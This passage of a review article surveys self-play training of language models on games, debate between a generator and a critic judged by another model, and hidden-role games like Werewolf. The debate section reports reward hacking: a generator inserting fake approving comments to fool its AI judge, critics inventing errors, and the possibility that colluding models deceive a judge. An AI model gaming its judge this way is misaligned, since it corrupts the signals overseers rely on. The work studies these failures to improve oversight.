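| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
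| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

For the smallest model, three runs with different random seeds gave almost the same result, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. But the large gains, of 8 to 10.5 points, were all in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The two models already trained to answer questions gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may mainly get a base model to use reasoning it could already do. The researchers' online overview of *SPIRAL* describes the process as selecting reasoning patterns from pretrained models.

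Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% of matches across six games, three of which it had never trained on. The base model won 18.7%, but an ordinary instruction-trained version won 57.6% without any training on the games.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also looked for skills that carried over from poker to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model calculated expected values in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. It worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, which they call near-perfect transfer. But working through cases is common in mathematics anyway, so the similar percentages don't show that the habit came from poker.

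Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is a stronger control. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 46.0, slightly above the 44.5 from training on games, which used no mathematics problems. Adding self-play after the mathematics training brought the model to 47.9. These results don't show that competition was responsible for the gains from games.

*MARSHAL* comes closest to testing the effect of competition. It trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players receive the same reward. It then tested each copy on mathematics and science questions when working alone, arguing with another copy, and working with another copy. Averaged over the three settings, training on tic-tac-toe added 2.1 points, poker 1.7 and Mini Hanabi 1.7. The games differ in other ways too, but these results suggest that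 the gain doesn't require a conflict of interest.

In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) independently trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with SPIRAL's published code and found a smaller effect. The model's average on the eight tests rose by 4.4 points, from 33.1 to 37.5, compared with 10.5 points in the original. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition did not change, and its score on another competition, AMC 2023, fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems out of 40. Their runs used about 30 GPU-hours, while the original used about 200 on faster chips, so this was not a full-scale replication.

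The two papers also report different MATH500 scores for the untrained model, 73.4% in the original and 65.8% in the rerun. That gap is larger than the 4.8-point gain that SPIRAL reported on the test. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most of them reported scores for the untrained models well below the official ones, so it was unclear how much the training had helped.

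Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins is too crude, because a rule such as "King beats Queen" wins poker games but is useless elsewhere. In their method, GPT-4 also scores the model's reasoning for how general it is (φ) and how well it develops over the game (ψ). The advantage becomes φA + 0.2ψ, where A is the ordinary advantage. This raised the average to 43.3, but part of the reward now depends on GPT-4's opinion of the reasoning, regardless of who won.

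### Credit for each turn

SPIRAL gives every move in a game the same advantage, so a blunder in a won game gets the same credit as the winning move. *MARSHAL* adds up the rewards from each turn onwards and subtracts the average of these sums for that seat:

Aₖ = (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K) − average

The order in which GRPO normalises and sums rewards affects the advantages. An earlier version for rewards at several steps normalises each reward first, then sums the results from each turn to the end of the game. Suppose a model wins one game in two turns and another in four, with a reward of 1 on the last turn of each and 0 on the others. The average reward per turn is 2/6, or 1/3. Subtracting this average at every turn gives the opening move an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 in the short game and 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 in the long one. The two wins get opposite signs only because the games differ in length.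 If the algorithm sums first, every sum is 1 and every advantage is 0.

*MARSHAL* tested its changes by removing them one at a time. The model trained on Kuhn poker scored 64 moving first in Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game it had never played. Training without turn-level advantages lowered that score to 32, and training without separate averages for each seat lowered it to 36. But removing turn-level advantages raised the score in Kuhn poker itself from 79 to 92, so the benefit was mainly in unfamiliar games. Separate averages made little difference in Mini Hanabi, where both seats earn similar rewards.

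A model trained on all three games performed best overall. It improved the average score by 3.5 points in the debate setting and 3.0 in the collaborative one, compared with 1.0 and 0.9 for SPIRAL. Working alone, it scored slightly lower than SPIRAL (62.8 against 63.8). Mixing cooperative and competitive games seems to help models work with or against each other more than it helps them reason alone.

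*MARSHAL*'s poker tests use an opponent that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. This is a much weaker test than measuring how exploitable an agent is. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium opponent, but anyone who notices the habit can win every round.

### When every game ends the same way

Self-play can also stop teaching the model anything. If every game ends in a draw, every reward is 0, so the baseline and every advantage are also 0. The advantages also fall to 0 if the first player always wins, because its baseline rises to 1 and the other player's falls to −1, matching their rewards.

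Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, observed this in games of open conversation. In one of them, Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. While a model trained on a negotiation game, its reward and the length of its games rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. They track the problem with match entropy, which measures how varied the results are:

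H = −(1/log 3) · Σ p log p

The sum runs over the shares of wins, draws and losses. H is 1 when all three are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way.

When H is low and the average reward has stopped changing, their method, DEPT, raises the baseline for the most common result and lowers it for the others. Suppose that 90% of games are draws, 5% are wins and 5% are losses, which gives H = 0.36, and that the average reward is now steady at 0 after ranging between −0.4 and 0.4 during training. A draw then gets an advantage of −0.32 instead of 0, a win gets 1.32 instead of 1, and a loss gets −0.68 instead of −1.

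The table shows the average percentage of games that the trained 4-billion-parameter models won against GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0. Two Dollar is a game about splitting a sum of money. All three games can end in a draw.

| Method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | 45.9 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| MARSHAL | 40.9 | 20.7 | 27.7 |
| GRPO | 42.0 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| DEPT | 56.7 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

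These are substantial improvements, but the method can't always distinguish failure from success. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so H is 0 and the average reward never changes. DEPT would then intervene at full strength and push both players away from an equilibrium. The games Wang and colleagues chose allow so many possible conversations that perfect play is unlikely. The adjusted baseline also depends on the result of the game, unlike an ordinary baseline. In effect, it changes the reward and penalizes both players for a draw.

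### Generating new games

Three games are a narrow basis for general skills, so *GameSmith* uses language models to write more. One model describes the rules of a new game, and another writes the code for legal moves, the next position and the winner. Fixed code handles rewards and hidden information, so a faulty game can't give both players the reward for winning. A model from a different family then writes its own version from the same description, and the system rejects the game if any result differs between the two versions. This produced 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three, they have 163 variants that differ in rules or board size.

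With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so RAE's baselines adjust too slowly. At SPIRAL's settings, a baseline that starts at 0 has moved only 23% of the way to the true average after five games. *GameSmith* replaces RAE with CRAB, which combines the average result of the other games of the same variant in the current batch with a prediction based on the variant's rules and size. The main runs weight the two equally, so if the other games averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is.

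The models first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games, then trained by self-play. Scores are averages over 13 reasoning tests.

| Model | Before | After imitation | Self-play, RAE | Self-play, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

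CRAB beat RAE by 0.5 to 2.2 points, and RAE left two models worse than before self-play. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the amount of imitation data fixed, raised the smallest model's score from 59.1 to 63.5.

Most of the improvement nevertheless came from imitation, and self-play with CRAB added only 0.3 to 2.8 points. Little of the imitation gain came from using games. When the smallest model imitated the same teacher solving ordinary reasoning problems, it scored 60.8, compared with 60.6 for SPIRAL's three games and 62.5 for the new ones. When it copied the moves without the reasoning, its score fell to 28.8. The written reasoning matters more than the contest, although games have the advantage that nobody has to supply the answers.

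### Cycling, and training against a population

A model in self-play can keep beating its previous version without improving overall, a problem called cycling. If a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first. SPIRAL's model won 51% to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, but that comparison would not reveal a slow cycle. Its rising win rate against a fixed Gemini model is better evidence of progress.

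The usual way to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies is to keep old versions of the policy as opponents, as Piche and colleagues do in social dilemmas. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm that does this systematically. It plays all the saved policies against each other, finds an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with rock, it first adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium is then an even mix of all three. No new policy can beat that mix, so PSRO stops, whereas simple self-play would return to rock.

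In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the training step with a language model that writes each new policy as a program. They tested the resulting mixtures in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, many of which play in patterns that an opponent can exploit. The scores below are rounds won minus rounds lost.

| Player | Average result | Worst result |
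|---|---|---|
| Programs improved by evolutionary search | +50.5 | −25.2 |
| Programs revised after losing | +159.8 | −37.7 |
| Programs written in one attempt | +130.2 | −66.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, predicting the next move | +193.2 | −67.2 |
| PSRO with a trained neural network | −108.9 | −423.2 |

Evolutionary search ranks first by worst result and fourth by average. It would overtake the revised programs on a combined score only if the worst result counted almost nine times as much as the average. Even that ordering is uncertain, since the worst results varied widely between runs. Choosing at random every round is the equilibrium strategy and would score about 0 in both columns. Its worst result would be the best in the table, but its average would be the second lowest because it never takes advantage of a weak opponent. The last row suggests that a population helps only if the training step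 can find good responses to it.

A league is a looser version of the same idea, in which agents train against a changing pool of other players and earlier versions of themselves. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, in leagues for the card game Exploding Kittens. One agent ranked first of 50 by total games won but eighth by number of opponents beaten. The two rankings can differ because an agent that wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 49% against two others has a better total than an agent that wins 52% against all three, even though the first agent beats one opponent and the second beats three.

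Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all groups of three formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If every pairing were a coin toss, the figure would be about 25%, so some cycles may reflect nearly equal players, but no single ranking can match the results within a cycle. Training opponents also affected the order. Agents that often trained against fixed outside players were the hardest to beat for outside opponents, including two language models, but they placed 17.7th of 20 on average in a playoff among the trained agents. The winner of an internal league may therefore not be the best agent against outside opponents.

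## Debaters trained to convince a judge

A program can check who won a game of tic-tac-toe or poker, but not whether a research summary is accurate or a plan is sensible, so a developer may have a second language model read the work and set the reward. This often teaches the model being trained to convince the judge, which can be easier than doing the task well. Debate training adds another player, who is rewarded for showing the judge what is wrong with the answer.

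### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by self-play on a zero-sum debate game. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

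The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play can come close to such an equilibrium. They present both as questions for experiments. The theory of zero-sum games shows that self-play can fail to approach an equilibrium even if both agents would tell the truth at every one.

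A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. The judge can't count them, so the agent must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The agent then has to split it in the same way. After 30 rounds, the agents disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

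Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play optimally, a judge limited to fast computations can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits, in which agents revealed pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

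### A flaw that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works only because the opponent knows which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with debates where the opponent doesn't know. A dishonest debater may be able to split a false claim into parts so that one part is false but neither debater can work out which.

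For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime and supports this with two claims: it has no factor from 2 up to some number X, and none from X up to its square root. At least one claim must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no computer can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. If an argument has 1,000 parts and one hidden flaw, challenging a part at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The flawed argument looks to the judge much like a long argument that is correct.

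In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which part to examine next, and it gains by finding one where the estimator's probability is wrong. Suppose that one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 90% probability. Any part the prover picks then has a 90% chance of being true, so the prover has no error to exploit. These estimates also imply one false part on average, so the estimator doesn't have to accept the whole argument.

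This protection restricts honest provers. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, explain that the guarantee covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the estimates for the parts don't greatly change the verdict on the whole argument. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is not stable. If the estimator rates each true step at 99% and treats the steps as independent, it gives the whole argument a 37% chance of being right.

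Guan and Hou also tried to train the two roles, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. The estimator learned from larger models' labels, and the prover learned with GRPO. Neither improved much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium do not carry over to gradient training. That conclusion is broader than their measurements support. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, so the experiment gives little evidence about where successful training would lead.

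*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### Early training with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. It trained Llama3-8B to argue about short stories against copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training favored speeches that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. An earlier attempt by Anthropic (2023) had produced no significant gain.

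Arnesen and colleagues also trained the model to persuade the judge with no opponent, a setup called consultancy. That model became more persuasive too, but the judge did not become more accurate.

In these debates, the researchers assigned the sides, so one copy of the model always had to defend a wrong answer. This setup can show whether debate makes judging easier, but not whether the model's own answers become more correct. More recent experiments let the model choose its answer.

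### Google DeepMind's experiment

The first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking came in August 2026, from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The study used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The same model, with the same weights, served as both the generator, which solves the problem, and the critic, which argues against the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights, which could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

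Each debate runs as follows:

1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of the eight votes in its favor. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

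If the generator wins six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1, but subtracting ½ from each would make the game zero-sum without changing what either player should do. There are separate penalties for bad formatting and overly long critiques.

To avoid sampling a group of replies at every turn, the algorithm picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it from the same starting point, and plays each version to the end. It updates the model only on that turn. About half of each batch trains the generator, and the rest trains the critic.

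The critic's reward depends only on the judge's votes, not on whether the solution is right. Suppose a solution is correct, and four different critiques leave it with 8, 8, 7 and 5 of the judge's eight votes. The critic's rewards are 0, 0, 0.125 and 0.375, averaging 0.125. If the algorithm compares each reward with that average, as GRPO does, it most strongly reinforces the critique that turned three votes against the correct solution. One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, whichever prompt it had.

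In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. A developer would keep only the generator's first answer from the debate, so dishonest critiques do no harm if they lead to better answers.

Whether they do depends on the judge. Let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge accepts answer a after reading critique c. The research group Arcadia Alignment describes the ideal generator as one that looks for the answer that survives the strongest critique:

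max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

This favors correct answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones after hearing the strongest critiques. The judge doesn't have to be right most of the time. If it accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still earns the generator 0.2 more on average than a wrong one. If the critic can get every answer rejected, all answers earn the same reward and the generator learns nothing.

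### Accuracy and the quality of the judge

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two single-player versions. In one, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on performance. Debate training never used the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems, % |
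|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7 |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3 |

With one more decimal place, the share of the gap that debate closed is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This is the 45% that the paper reports. The figure is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of that run's 95% interval, the share would rise to 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really the higher of the two, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

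They consider what happened after the peak more important than the two-point difference. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its highest level for the rest of the run. This matters in practice because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

To follow the judge's quality, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

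MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 70 and rejects 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.51. If the generator then learns to get 28 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, the judge's accuracy falls only to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.22.

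The MCC fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Without a critic, the generator learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or an approving opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

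One of these solutions concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The eighth of nine letters is already typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are left. It added imaginary comments such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted the solution. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total over all 128 choices is 704.

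This kind of writing did not appear under debate, even late in training, although the generator still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. Some critiques were useful. In one debate, the generator found a minimum by assuming a value that no positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed out the mistake in under 100 words, and the judge ruled correctly.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. A single-player run at the same lower rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower learning. Slower learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since debate also reached a higher peak.

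Kenton and colleagues also played each role against versions of the other from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator kept improving for roughly the first 40% of the run and the critic for the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear cycling, but, as in SPIRAL's test, the versions they compared were close together in training.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

A judge that can't solve the problems itself has to rely more on the debate. To test this, Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. They compared the generator alone, the generator with a critic, and a longer version in which the generator answers the critique. The judge's MCC fell most with the generator alone and least with the longer version. With the extra round, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did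 with a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the extra round showed no benefit.

The arguments were poor. Critiques often contained invented quotations or false claims that the generator had misread the question, and the generator's replies used capital letters and accusations. A critique alone easily swayed the weak judge, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it also saw the reply. A debate can therefore improve the reward even if people would not want to read it.

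In another test, the generator's prompt included an instruction to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Early solutions sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but later ones looked like ordinary attempts to solve the problem. The generator earned reward when the judge accepted its answer, and correct answers were apparently easier to defend, so it learned to ignore the instruction.

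With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also gave the critic a misleading prompt that told it to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. The critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, so the reward discourages defending wrong solutions but not attacking correct ones. The critic therefore kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge became less reliable than with an ordinary critic, but the generator's accuracy improved about as much.

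Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because the model had no goal of its own to protect, only an instruction that lowered its reward when followed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

### The critic that won by writing more

None of this worked without a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. When every answer gets a reward near 0, the reward no longer trains the generator to produce correct ones.

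The critic also has an advantage because it moves second and can adapt its critique to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will stand up to any critique. The word limits offset this advantage. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. But a short limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training results in a hacked judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

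Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) seems to show the effect of a looser limit. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of their game, where the critic spoke last, it would first say the solution looked correct and then attack it in the final turn.

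Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. The generator can still improve as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, even if it rejects most of both. But this is fragile, because a slightly more persuasive critic could eliminate the remaining difference in acceptance rates.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on MATH, an older set of problems that the model could mostly solve before training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Wells and colleagues therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens so that it could still improve. Easy problems also leave the critic few real errors to find. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 5 times, and any further reward has to come from misleading the judge. A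 critic limited to short reasoning may also have trouble finding the real errors.

The length of the critiques may matter just as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, well above DeepMind's largest limit of 150, and DeepMind's critic exploited the judge when it could write freely. DeepMind also used more capable models and updated all of their weights. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. A run on DeepMind's problems with a limit of 500 words would be informative.

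### Whether the critic has to learn

A frozen critic, which is prompted rather than trained, would need less compute than a trained one and could not learn tricks against the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary runs and found them no better than no critic. They concluded that training both players together is essential.

Arcadia Alignment found no such benefit when it used best-of-N as a substitute for training. Its researchers collected 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then had a judge score every pair. To simulate a stronger generator, they drew several solutions and kept the one with the highest score. Ten draws give the top-ranked of the 50 solutions an 18% chance of being chosen (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 2% for a single draw. They simulated a stronger critic in the same way.

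On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique to each solution reversed this. Choosing the most damaging of several critiques made no further measurable difference on coding problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs.

The two results may be compatible. Best-of-N treats every question separately, so the generator can't discover a trick that works on all of them, such as imitating an approving judge. A generator trained with reinforcement learning can, and a frozen critic might then stop being useful. Kenton and colleagues saw signs that such tricks spread easily. When they cut the training data to a fifth, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems much better than skill at mathematics, probably because the judge makes the same mistakes on every kind of problem. However, Arcadia's main experiments covered only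 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit, and DeepMind's evidence against frozen critics is preliminary.

### Which judges a debate helps

All these results depend on the judge making better decisions after reading a critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A stronger model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 score rose compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

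| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections without testing them. Neither condition held in those two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update that adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement more simply, as a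 minimum level of capability for the judge.

When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This correction is more valuable for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Further rounds of argument did not improve the results, which agrees with DeepMind's finding for its full-strength judge.

In these tests, the critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was a sign that something might be wrong. A critic trained on 1 − r objects to nearly everything, so the judge can learn only from the details of an objection and has to check them. The second condition therefore matters more in training than in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

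DeepMind's team found a related limit when it rewarded a critic for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a critic trained to label solutions as correct or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. The model could learn to recognise errors, but the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict or too inconsistent to be easily convinced.

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technology, and another argued for a false one. The five human experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not raise accuracy, which went from 51.3%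 to 48.8%.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without beliefs added to their prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The title therefore overstates the contrast. People started below the 50% they would get by guessing and ended slightly above it, while these two models had much less room to improve. The debaters also weren't trained against these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would resist a critic that had learned their weaknesses.

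People who are right 57.6% of the time would mislabel more than four in ten statements if their judgments were used as the reward. A weighted vote among several people brought accuracy to 65.3%, but it also multiplies the work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider fast human judgments hopelessly impractical for tasks where one attempt can take millions of tokens. They expect people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results, while models cast the votes.

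## Team against team in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, a small team hides among a larger one, and the players judge one another. In a debate, by contrast, each side knows its opponent and the judge has no stake in the result. The hidden players usually know each other, while most members of the larger team know only their own role. A villager therefore has to share information with allies it can't identify, and the werewolves hear everything it says. A werewolf has to sound like a villager while persuading the others to vote against a real one.

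Hidden-role games are zero-sum between teams, but teammates win or lose together. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rigorous definition of an equilibrium for these games and computed exact equilibria for Avalon with five and six players. Researchers who train language models on these games mostly report win rates instead, which depend on the opponents.

### The rules of six-player Werewolf

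He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used a version of Werewolf in which two werewolves play against a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. Each round has two halves:

1. At night, the werewolves choose a player to kill, and the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Once per game, the Witch can save the victim, and once per game it can poison someone.
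2. By day, the program announces the deaths, each living player speaks once, and all vote at the same time. The player with the most votes dies.

The villagers' side wins when both werewolves are dead. The werewolves win as soon as they equal or outnumber the others.

If the Witch does nothing, the villagers can lose the game at the first vote. Two werewolves face three other players after the first night, so executing an innocent player makes the numbers equal and the werewolves win. If the group executes a werewolf instead, the second night leaves one werewolf and two others, and the villagers must execute the remaining werewolf at the next vote. If the votes were random, the villagers would win 2/5 × 1/3 of the games, or about 13%.

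### One result, many messages

A program can check who won, so the reward is verifiable but very coarse. In work by He and colleagues, the model played each deal of roles eight times. GRPO compared the eight results and gave each game's advantage to every turn the trained model took in it. If the model's side wins two of the eight games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each of the model's turns gets +1.73 in a won game and −0.58 in a lost one. As in SPIRAL, a blunder in a won game gets the same credit as a good move in the same game.

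Such errors average out only over many games. Suppose half of a player's speeches are good and lead to a win 55% of the time, while the other half are poor and lead to a win 45% of the time. A good speech has an average advantage of 0.1, but each game gives it +1 or −1. It takes about 400 games with a good speech before that average is twice its standard error.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and found this signal unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38, and in Avalon it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39.

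The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. In this game, a good team tries to complete missions that hidden evil players can sabotage. If the good team succeeds, the evil Assassin can still win by correctly identifying Merlin, a special player on the good side. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily. It wrote short messages of agreement during the missions and concentrated on the final guess. Much of its reward depended on that guess, so less of the credit went to the wrong moves.

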